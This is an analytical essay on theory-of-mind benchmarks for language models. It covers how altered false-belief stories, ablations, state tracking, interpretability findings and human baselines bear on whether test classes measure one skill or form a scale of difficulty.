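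The gift box story needs a new comparison story. A tester could keep the box, the parents and the licorice the same in both versions and change only the card. One card would say "truffles", and the other would say that Esther's parents are sure she will like the present. Esther should expect truffles either way, so a lower score on the second version would come from having to work out what the card implies. The difference in scores would still reflect several inferences at once, because the class combines them by design.

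### Putting the missing inferences back

Pi and colleagues used a method called SCALPEL ("Selective Comparison of Adversarial Linguistic Prompts to Explain Lacunae"), which adds to a story the inferences that a reader normally makes. If a model fails because it doesn't realize that people can see into a transparent container, stating this in the story should correct its answer.

Two OpenAI models each answered every version of the 14 stories, including the one about Anna's ice cream labeled "jam", 20 times. Each model therefore gave 280 answers per version. Guessing would score 50%.

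| Version of the story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent container, nothing added | 22% | 20% |
| "See-through" replaces "transparent" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside | 19% | 20% |
| She looks at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She reads, looks and recognizes what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She reads, looks and recognizes what the label says | not tested | 27% |
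| She reads, looks and visualizes what is inside | not tested | 56% |

The order of looking and reading made little difference, so the models were not just choosing whatever the story mentioned last. Even when Anna looked at the container, both models did worse than guessing.

Pi and colleagues preregistered the first six versions and added the last two to test other explanations for GPT-4's large gain when Anna recognized the contents. The extra text between the label and the answer seems unlikely to explain most of the gain, because the version about recognizing what the label says also adds text there and helped far less. Mentioning Anna's mind might prompt a model to think about her beliefs, but this explains at most part of the gain, because "visualizes" also refers to her mind and raised the score only to 56%. That control is imperfect, because someone who visualizes what is inside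 a container may be picturing either the ice cream or the jam.

A tester who saw only GPT-4's 20% score might have concluded that it didn't understand transparency. The edits suggest that it mainly failed to infer that a person who looks at something knows what it is. That inference is much closer to theory of mind than understanding transparency is, so the class may be more relevant to the test's purpose than its name suggests.

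GPT-4's score also depended on the choice of stories. Before Pi and colleagues added anything, it answered one of the 14 stories correctly in all 20 runs, which accounted for 20 of its 57 correct answers. It averaged 14% on the other 13. On a class of seven stories like these, it would average 14% without the easy story and 26% with it, which is a reason to be careful with a suite of seven plots.

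A single class can involve two reasoning demands. The Bonn class with transparent containers includes both contents stories and transfer stories. In the transfer stories, the character also has to come back into the room and notice that the object has moved.

### Is knowing about transparency part of theory of mind?

*ToMChallenges* (Ma, Gao and Xu, 2023) objects to the transparent bag for a more basic reason. It argues that a valid test must require the test-taker to infer a mental state from physical events and to keep that state separate from their own. The paper suggests that the transparent bag may instead test general knowledge about what such a bag reveals, as well as a judgment about whether people trust a label or their own eyes.

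Applied strictly, these criteria would exclude much of the Bonn suite. When the bag is transparent, Esther believes what the reader knows to be true, so a model doesn't have to distinguish her belief from the truth. The same is true of most of Ullman's other changes. The criteria would also exclude the sentiment class, because Ma and colleagues do not want tests to depend on emotions or intentions.

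One could reply that attributing a belief always takes general knowledge. Someone who reads about Sally and Anne has to know that people can't see through walls and that chocolate stays where somebody puts it. The Smarties test requires knowing that packaging usually describes the contents. Pi and colleagues make a similar point when they say that the step from looking to recognizing is arguably a crucial part of theory of mind.

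Ma and colleagues' sample story supports this reply. Neila finds a vest in a bag labeled "plate", closes the bag and puts it back. Juanita then enters the attic and sees the bag. According to the answer key, she expects to find a plate, but the story never says that she read the label. Readers have to infer that from her seeing the bag, much as readers of Anna's story have to infer that Anna saw the ice cream. The question also begins "After Juanita opened the bag", by which time she could see the vest.

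The objection is more useful as advice on interpreting a failure. A tester can separately ask the model whether a person can see what is in a transparent bag. If the model answers yes and still predicts that Esther expects vegetables, it has the general knowledge but fails to apply it to her.

### Giving the bookkeeping to a program

A false-belief story also tests reading and memory, because the model has to work out who did what and where everything ended up. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a test's difficulty comes from reading and memory by having a program do part of the work.

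They wrote rules for seven actions in the Planning Domain Definition Language, a notation for stating when an action is possible and what it changes. The actions are move, open, close, grab, drop, ask and tell. The rules also record what each character has seen and heard. A language model translates the opening situation and then the events into this notation. The program carries out the actions in order, ignores any that are impossible, and records the situation after each one. The language model then answers the question using that record.

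The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on two tests. MMToM-QA questions are about the beliefs and goals of one person moving around a house, while MuMa-ToM questions involve several people who act and talk.

| Setting | MMToM-QA | MuMa-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with chain-of-thought prompting only | 61.4% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4o also writes the rules for the notation | 74.9% | 78.9% |
| Fixed rules, but no record from the program | 77.4% | 79.6% |
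| Fixed rules and the program's record | 88.3% | 88.8% |
| People | 82.5% | 93.5% |

The program's record raised accuracy from 74.7% to 80.0% on FanToM, a test about conversations that some characters only partly hear. People score 87.5%. Yi and colleagues conclude that models lose points on the three tests mainly because they read and track unreliably, not because they reason poorly about beliefs.

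That conclusion depends on what counts as tracking. The program's record includes what each character has seen. In a story like Sally and Anne's, working out who saw the move is most of the task, and many psychologists would count it as theory of mind. GPT-4o scores higher when a program does this work, but that doesn't tell us whether the work is tracking or theory of mind.

Some errors remained even with the record. Yi and colleagues read 40 of them, 20 from each test in the table. In 13 cases the record was wrong or incomplete, and in the other 27 GPT-4o reasoned badly from a correct record. In one story, Karen opens a microwave, sees chips and leaves them there. GPT-4o inferred that she was looking for chips, but she probably wasn't, since she left them behind.

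Yi and colleagues propose that designers run the same check on their own tests. A designer writes rules for the events in the stories, then compares a model's scores when it has to write its own rules, when it has fixed rules but no record, and when it has fixed rules and a record. If the model solves nearly everything with both, the test mostly measures reading and tracking. Any errors that remain are better evidence of trouble with beliefs or intentions.

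The Bonn classes would probably give different results on this check. The seven actions don't cover labels, transparency or ripening, so someone would have to add rules for them. In the transparency class, a rule that anyone near a transparent container sees what is in it would handle most of the reasoning. But in the story about the untrustworthy sister, the program would record only that Aya heard her say "sweet sauce", and the model would still have to infer what Aya believes as a result.

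### Do different stories use the same mechanism?

A model can use the same internal mechanism for two stories that make different demands. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) looked for such a mechanism in open-weight models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

The researchers' stories are a few sentences long. Some state the belief outright, for example that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is red. In others, the model has to infer the belief. For example, Anna paints the cup blue, then Ben paints it red. Carol sees Anna paint it but doesn't see Ben do so, so she should think the cup is blue. The researchers ran a model on two stories with different colors and copied a small part of its internal activity from one run into the other. If the answer changed from blue to red, the copied part carried the information about color.

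The part of the model that controlled stated beliefs also controlled beliefs the model had to work out, and vice versa. In models without instruction training, this part's effect on the other kind of story was 74% to 97% as strong as its effect on the kind researchers had used to find it. When the model had to work out the belief, changing which painter Carol saw changed the answer in about 99% of cases. But when the story stated the belief, adding a sentence about what the character saw left the answer unchanged in 95% to 100% of cases.

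Steele and colleagues conclude that a model can reach a belief by two routes but stores the result in the same place. That place doesn't separate beliefs from facts, since copying its contents changed answers about the real color almost as much as answers about the believed one. The model separates the two when it processes the question, as other parts of its activity select either the character's view or the facts. Copying one of these parts switched the answer from the real color to the believed one, or the reverse, without bringing in the other story's color. Removing the part that selects the belief cut OLMo 2's accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero.

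If the same is true of longer stories, a model could fail the transparent-bag test because it doesn't infer what Esther can see, even if it can separate beliefs from facts. A low score in one class would then be weak evidence about the mechanism that all the classes share. The difference between the two routes also matters for the induction class, because its short printed version states Esther's belief, while the longer one leaves more of it for the model to infer.

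The study can't show how far the sharing extends. Its characters learn things only by seeing them, and its stories contain no misleading labels, liars or ripening fruit. The researchers also did not find where the model works out a character's belief, so it may process the transparent-bag and trickster tests in entirely different ways up to that point.

### What should the test measure, and how do people do?

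Whether a class needs to isolate one demand depends on the tester's purpose. Hu and colleagues give the example of an application that could harm its users emotionally or physically. Its developers may want a model that keeps track of people's beliefs however complicated the situation, so a story that mixes several demands is a fair test for them. A scientist who wants to know whether a model can attribute beliefs at all needs what Hu and colleagues call a "pure" test, in which nothing else is likely to cause a failure. Developmental psychologists have found signs of theory of mind in younger children by reducing a task's other demands.

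Hu and colleagues would also prefer tests of the underlying computation to a growing list of behaviors. They point to AGENT, a benchmark that keeps a principle fixed and changes the scene. A model might learn from examples in which someone saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit, then be tested on whether it expects someone to go through a hole in a barrier instead of walking around it. The Bonn suite instead keeps the plot fixed and changes what the model has to infer. A test that took the same approach as AGENT could check whether a model understands that seeing leads to knowing by using a transparent bag, a window, a mirror and an open door.

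Both purposes require human scores, which the Bonn suite lacks. Nickel and colleagues write that Llama 3 and DBRX often exceed human baselines on the classic stories, but leave collecting human data on the altered stories to future work.

Scores from other tests suggest that people would not get everything right. On *ToMBench* (2024), a broad set of theory-of-mind tasks, people averaged 85.4% and the best model, a version of GPT-4, averaged 75.3%. But GPT-4 beat people on the standard false-belief stories. *ToMBench* attributes this to examples of these stories being fairly abundant.

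The most relevant human data come from the follow-up by Strachan and colleagues, in which people failed two of four altered stories. Pi and colleagues cite this follow-up as evidence about contents stories with a transparent container, but it used transfer stories, so it doesn't directly cover Esther's bag. It also didn't include stories with tricksters, ripening fruit or presents.

Human scores would change how to interpret a drop in a model's score. Suppose a model falls from 95% to 45% when the bag becomes transparent, and people fall from 95% to 60%. An unclear story or a debatable answer key could then explain 35 of the model's 50 lost points, and only the other 15 would set it apart from people. The two drops might still have different causes, so researchers would need to examine the wrong answers.

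Collecting these scores would be manageable. If each person read one version of each plot, about 550 people would be enough to test the main belief question in all 68 Bonn versions with about 50 readers per version, as in Strachan and colleagues' follow-up. An observed score of 70% from 50 people would have a 95% interval of roughly 56% to 81%, which is too wide to rank the classes but narrow enough to identify stories that most readers misunderstand.

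### Stating a belief and using it

The Bonn questions ask what a character thinks or what is really the case. In everyday life, people attribute beliefs mainly to use them, for example to predict what someone will do next. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can also use beliefs this way, with 1,147 two-sentence stories.

In one story, Mary picks up a can of Pringles with moldy chips in it at a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to answer whether Mary is likely to know about the mold, whether she will pay for the can or report the mold, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "notices", so the model has to infer that nobody can see into a closed can. The table gives accuracy for five of the 21 models, none of them current. Guessing would score 50% on each question.

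| Model | Does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

All five models almost always recognized that the character didn't know. They did much worse when they had to use that fact without being prompted to consider it. Scores as low as GPT-4o's 15% can't come from guessing, and they suggest that the model judged Mary as if she knew what the reader knows.

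Asking models to write out their reasoning steps helped only partly. In another story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and a neighbor sees her. GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbor would keep a safe distance and call animal control, without considering that the neighbor could not know about the snake. Reminding a model of its own answer to the first question worked better. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 67% to 97% on predicting behavior and from 25% to 84% on judging it. GPT-4o reached 83% on behavior but only 42% on judgment.

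The judgment question may not isolate one demand either. "Reasonable" can mean that a decision made sense given what Mary knew or that it turned out well, and buying moldy chips turns out badly. The behavior question is harder to misread, but GPT-5 still scored 34 points lower on it than on the question about what the character knows.

Even in SimpleToM, the model is not a participant in the story. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) calls the classic tests "spectatorial" because the test-taker predicts events without taking part in them. The paper distinguishes the ability to link cues about someone's mind to their behavior from the ability to plan how to change that person's mind. A model could do the first by association alone, but the second requires some grasp of what causes people to believe things.

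Riemer and colleagues (2025) argue that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken for a related reason. According to Nickel and colleagues' summary, Riemer and colleagues distinguish literal theory of mind (predicting what others will do) from functional theory of mind (adapting one's own behavior in response). Their example is a game of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent who always plays Rock. Models reliably predicted the opponent's next move but struggled to adapt their own play. Nickel and colleagues take this as a sign that models partly rely on memorization or shortcuts. But a model could also understand the opponent and still play poorly because it follows the standard advice for this game, which is to mix one's moves at random.

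## Do the classes form a scale of difficulty?

The ten altered classes in the Bonn suite differ in kind, although the phrase "complexity class" suggests levels of difficulty. Nickel and colleagues named them after what changes in the story, such as the container, the label or the speaker. An examiner knows in advance that a four-digit sum ought to be harder than a two-digit one, but these classes have no such built-in order. The researchers ranked them afterwards, by how much each one lowered the models' scores.

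Such a ranking could still serve as a scale if it stayed much the same across scenes, prompts and models. The 2026 results are detailed enough to check this for all three.

### Ranking the classes by score

Two classes are clearly easy. When the models answered directly, adding unrelated information lowered their average on the false-belief scenes by half a point, and asking about another character raised it by four points. Over all 16 scenes, neither class lowered the average by more than about one point. When the models wrote out steps, both classes averaged 11 to 13 points below the unaltered stories, but they still had the highest averages of the ten classes.

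The order of the other eight depends on which scenes one counts. For the direct answers, the table gives the number of models for which each class caused one of the five largest drops. Nickel and colleagues call a class challenging if that number is at least four. A range means that classes tied for fifth place.

| Class | All scenes | False-belief scenes alone |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic change | 6 | 1–2 |
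| Preposition | 5 | 4 |
| Uninformative label | 5 | 4–5 |
| Sentiment | 5 | 4–5 |
| Untrustworthy testimony | 4 | 4–5 |
| Late label | 2 | 4 |
| Induction | 2 | 2–3 |
| Transparent container | 1 | 5 |
| Other character's belief | 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated information | 0 | 0 |

On the false-belief scenes, six of the ten classes count as challenging, so the rule does little to pick out the hardest ones.

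Automatic change and transparent containers nearly swap ranks between the two columns. Over all scenes, automatic change had the lowest score for five of the six models, tied with prepositions for one of them. On the false-belief scenes alone, its average was higher than those of seven other altered classes.

The reversal comes from the other 14 scenes in each version, which ask about the facts or a true belief. On these scenes, the models averaged about 67% for automatic change, the lowest of any class, and about 89% for transparent containers, as high as for the unaltered stories.

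In the mango story, the hard part is tracking the facts, because the color changes while Charlie's belief about it stays the same. In the transparent-bag story, the narrator states the contents, and the hard part is realizing that Esther can see them. Tracking facts and working out beliefs are separate skills, and a model can be weak at either one.

The reversal doesn't show that the models understood Charlie well, because a model that forgot about the ripening would also say that he expects green mangoes. A tester could rule this out by accepting the belief answer only when the model also gives the mangoes' actual color.

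Most of the disagreement between the order over all scenes and the order on the false-belief scenes comes from automatic change. The rank correlation between the two orders, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.59. Without automatic change, it rises to 0.90.

The prompt also changes the order. With written steps, untrustworthy testimony moves from eighth-easiest to third-easiest on the false-belief scenes, and automatic change moves from third to sixth.

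The ranking of classes by difficulty is only loosely consistent across models. For direct answers on the false-belief scenes, the average rank correlation between two models is 0.37, and it falls to 0.03 without the two easy classes. When the models write out steps, the averages are higher, at 0.47 for all ten classes and 0.29 for the remaining eight. For example, with written steps, prepositions are in the harder half of the eight for every model.

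Each class has so few scenes that chance errors would hide some of the agreement even if a real order existed. The scores therefore don't rule out a scale, but they support little more than dividing the classes into two easy ones and eight harder ones.

### A scale built from children's answers

Psychologists have built a scale of this kind for children. Wellman and Liu (2004), in *Scaling of Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, first reviewed studies that had compared children's understanding of different mental states. They then gave seven tasks to 75 children, aged from just under three to six and a half. Five of the tasks form the scale, from easiest to hardest:

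1. **Diverse desires:** another person may want a different snack from the one the child prefers.
2. **Diverse beliefs:** another person may have a different idea of where something is, when the child doesn't know who is right.
3. **Knowledge access:** a person who has never looked in a drawer doesn't know what is in it.
4. **Contents false belief:** a person who has seen only the outside of a familiar box will be wrong about its unusual contents.
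5. **Hidden emotion:** a person can feel one way and look another.

On a perfect scale, called a Guttman scale, anyone who passes a task also passes all the easier ones. 80% of the children fit this pattern exactly. Only six of the 32 possible combinations of passes and failures on five tasks fit the scale, so a child who passed or failed each task by coin toss would fit 19% of the time. Because most children fit the scale, a total score also indicates which tasks a child passed. A child who passes three tasks has probably passed the three easiest.

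The same test can be applied to the six Bonn models by ordering the classes by average score and counting a class as passed if a model scored above 50% on that class's false-belief scenes. When the models answered directly, only Llama 2 and Mixtral fit the scale exactly. Yi passed the preposition class, which had the lowest average, but failed six easier classes. DBRX passed the uninformative-label class, the second hardest, but failed four easier ones. When the models wrote out their steps, only Mixtral fit.

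This test even favors the scale, because the order comes from the same six models. But one or two answers can decide whether a model passes a class, so some of the misfits may be due to chance. Six models are also a very small sample compared with 75 children.

The children's order can't simply replace the Bonn ranking. Most of the Bonn false-belief scenes are variations on the fourth task, or on the unexpected-transfer task, which tests the same understanding. Wellman and Liu's scale shows what children usually understand before that point, not whether a liar or a transparent bag should make the fourth task harder.

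### Counting what a reader has to track

Another approach is to calculate a story's difficulty before anyone answers it. Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A Notion of Complexity for Theory of Mind via Discrete World Models*, do this by counting states. The tester identifies what the question is about, which may be an object's location or somebody's belief about it, and counts the states it goes through in the story. Everything else counts at a discount, because a reader has to notice it and decide that it doesn't matter:

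complexity = T(what the question is about) + τ × (sum of T for everything else)

T is the number of states, and τ is a weight that they set between 0.05 and 0.2.

*Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2024), a bachelor's thesis on the same work, includes a short story that can serve as an example. Jackson and Chloe are in the hall, and some boots are in the bathtub. Jackson leaves for the dining room, and Chloe moves the boots to the pantry. The table counts the states for three questions about this story.

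| Question | Answer | States to track | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the boots really? | Pantry | In the bathtub; in the pantry | 2 |
| Where will Chloe look for them? | Pantry | The same two, since Chloe is there for both | 2 |
| Where does Chloe think that Jackson will look? | Bathtub | In the bathtub with Jackson present; in the bathtub after he has left; in the pantry without his knowledge | 3 |

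Jackson's departure doesn't move the boots, but it adds a state to the third question because he can no longer see what happens to them. If a hat also moved from a hook to a shelf to the floor, each of its three states would be weighted by τ. With τ at 0.1, they would add 0.3 to each total.

To test the measure, Huang and colleagues took 50 problems from each of five test sets and labeled the states by hand. They compared the results with the average error rate of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mixtral and Llama 3 under chain-of-thought prompting, and reported a strong correlation. By this measure, FanToM, a test about conversations that some characters only partly hear, was the most complex. ToMi, a set of Sally-Anne stories written by a program, was second, and the altered stories by Shapira and colleagues were third. The simplest were a set of logic puzzles and a set of questions about everyday social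 situations.

Another experiment used a prompting method that splits a story into parts and has the model describe the situation after each one. The best number of parts tended to be higher for stories with more states, which suggests that the number of states reflects something about how models process a story.

The correlation with errors is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it compares only five test sets, which also differ in other ways. The models had to answer the FanToM questions in their own words, while the logic puzzles asked only whether a conclusion followed. FanToM's conversations are also much longer than a story about boots. GPT-3.5 continued 484 of 761 ToMi extracts word for word, so ToMi was evidently in its training data, and its error rate there may be too low. A better test would compare questions about the same story, as the table does, and check whether errors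 rise with the count.

The count makes some clearly wrong predictions about the Bonn stories. In the unaltered story, Esther's belief has two states, first "unknown" and then "vegetables". If the bag is transparent, she knows about the sweets from the start, so her belief has only one state. The belief of a character who can't read the label also has one state, "unknown". By this count, both altered stories should be easier than the original, but the models' direct answers were about 30 points less accurate on them. Esther's belief about the gift box has two states, as in the original story, but the models again scored about 30 points lower.

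The count matches the models' results better for unrelated information. The objects around Aya's bottle never change, so with τ set to 0.1 they add very little to the count, and the models' scores barely dropped on this class.

State counting measures how much a reader has to keep track of. Most of the Bonn alterations change how a reader works out a single belief without changing that amount, so the count can't rank them.

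### Beliefs about beliefs

A third kind of scale counts layers of belief. A first-order question is about what Aya thinks is in the bottle, and a second-order question is about what her sister thinks Aya thinks is in it. The Bonn questions are all first-order, although the gift-box story requires some reasoning about what Esther believes her parents believe. The evidence that more layers make a question harder is mixed.

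*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested models on creating beliefs instead of answering questions about them. A model might have to make one character wrongly believe that an object is in a certain room. It could show her the object there, send her out and then move it. The model can direct characters into and out of rooms, move objects, and change an object's properties, such as the temperature of a minibar.

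Slater and colleagues used 24 basic goals, each involving a true or false belief of the first or second order. They combined up to three goals per task and set the tasks in five places, including a hospital and a wedding reception, for a total of 600 tasks. Six models attempted all of them. Forty people, who had first passed two simple tasks, each did 15 using a click-and-drag display.

People and models all did better when the goal was only to arrange people and objects, without creating a belief. On the tasks involving false beliefs, the older models did worse on second-order goals than on first-order ones, while people and the newer models seemed to find the two equally hard.

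Slater and colleagues still say their results support earlier findings that higher-order tasks are harder. The results do support this for the older models and for the difference between goals with and without beliefs, but not for the step from first to second order in people and newer models. The screening may also have removed the people most likely to struggle with second-order tasks.

Success fell as the number of goals in a task increased. GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to outperform people. Success also depended heavily on whether the belief was true or false. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of achieving a false-belief goal were about a sixth of its odds for a true-belief goal, since it had to control what the character did not see as well as what she saw.

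Ordinary questions don't give a consistent order either. *AnaToM* (Suzuki, Ishigaki and Maeda, 2025) used a program to write stories with a set number of characters, objects, containers and events, so a tester can add a fourth character, for example, and keep everything else the same. It tested four models on 1,000 stories, each with three to five characters and four events. The table gives their accuracy on questions about beliefs.

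| Question | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True belief, first order | 45.1% | 52.0% | 57.4% | 82.9% |
| True belief, second order | 27.2% | 35.6% | 42.6% | 69.4% |
| False belief, first order | 40.4% | 27.5% | 29.7% | 74.1% |
| False belief, second order | 35.9% | 55.4% | 3.7% | 54.6% |

For true beliefs, the second layer lowered every model's score by 13 to 18 points. For false beliefs, it lowered three models' scores by 5 to 26 points but doubled the score of Llama 3 70B. That model did better on true beliefs at the first order and on false beliefs at the second. A nested question may have made it more likely to answer that somebody was mistaken, which would raise its score on false beliefs even if it was no better at working out who knew what.

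### Sorting by type of mental state

Some tests sort their questions by the mental state involved rather than by level. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tests 22 models on 8,513 items covering 46 types of task, mostly from psychology. It groups the tasks into categories such as belief, desire, emotion, knowledge and perception. The Bonn suite covers only beliefs and varies how a character comes to hold one.

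Most scores on emotion, desire and non-literal language were between 80% and 95%. The median on perception, which includes working out what a scene looks like from someone else's position, was only about 20%. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. A median below that suggests the models systematically chose particular wrong answers, perhaps the ones describing the scene from the wrong viewpoint.

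Children also find some mental states easier than others, but the models' strengths don't follow the human pattern. Tong and colleagues suggest this may be a case of Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with things people find easy.

The categories aren't levels of difficulty, because tasks within one category can differ greatly in how hard they are. Of two tasks about desires, the models averaged about 95% on one about a person with several desires, but about 60% on the "yummy-yucky" task, which psychologists developed to test whether toddlers understand that other people like different foods. Mixtral scored nearly 100% on the first and about 65% on the second, where a small Llama 2 model scored below 20%. By comparison, adding a second layer to a false-belief question lowered the average by about 15 points.

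The categories can also hide why a model fails. A question about what Esther believes is in a transparent bag would count as a belief question, but a model may get it wrong because it doesn't work out what she can see. Giving the same models a perception test and the transparent-bag test would show whether those that do badly on the first also tend to fail the second.

### What a scale for models would need

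Because the Bonn suite never deliberately combines two of its alterations in one story, its classes can't build on each other the way the levels of a scale should. A story about a liar, for example, doesn't include the difficulty of a label the character can't read, so there is no reason to expect a model that passes the liar story to pass the label story.

A scale could keep the plot and the character's belief the same while adding steps to how the character reaches that belief. In every version of the example below, Aya's bottle holds sweet sauce but is labelled "spicy sauce", and she should expect spicy sauce. She knows that sweet and spicy sauce are the only two possibilities.

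| Level | What happens | What the model has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aya reads the label | She believes the label |
| 2 | Aya can't read, and her honest brother reads the label to her | She believes her brother, and so the label |
| 3 | Aya can't read, and her sister, who usually says the opposite of the truth, tells her that the label says "sweet sauce" | She reverses her sister's claim, then believes the label |
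| 4 | The same as level 3, but the question is what the brother, who overheard and knows how Aya sees their sister, thinks Aya expects | He follows Aya's reasoning |

At levels 3 and 4, the story must leave out the label's actual text, or a model could pass by copying it. Each level would also need a swapped copy and true-belief controls, as in Kosinski's procedure, because a model that always answered "spicy sauce" would otherwise pass all four levels.

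Adding alterations doesn't always add steps. If Aya can't read but the bottle is transparent and she recognizes the sauce, she doesn't need to read the label. A combination belongs higher on the scale only if the character needs both steps to arrive at the belief.

Such stories would also show whether combining steps is hard in itself. If a model passes level 2 in 80% of plots and correctly reverses a liar's claim 75% of the time, it should pass level 3 in about 60% of plots, assuming the two kinds of error are independent. A score of 30% would mean that it has trouble using the two steps together. The drop that Slater and colleagues found when they combined goals doesn't answer this question, because their goals did not have to build on each other. Here, the model needs the result of one step to do the next.

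The order would then have to hold for models that weren't used to set it. A tester would fix the levels first, write enough plots to measure each level, and check whether models that pass a higher level also pass the lower levels of the same plot. The children's 80% is a reasonable target. The check should include both direct answers and written steps, because changing the prompt changed the order of the Bonn classes. It should also cover models from several developers, because the extra layer in *AnaToM* lowered three models' scores on false beliefs but raised the fourth's. People should be tested too, since an order that holds for models may not hold for them.

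The levels would also need to cover a wide range of difficulty. *CogToM* reports average scores between 90% and 100% on many questions of the kinds used in earlier tests, so these questions no longer distinguish the models well. Aya's first level might have the same problem with current models, but it would still help catch a model that passes a higher level for the wrong reason. For instance, a model that passes level 3 and fails level 2 may be reversing whatever anyone tells Aya, whether or not she trusts them.
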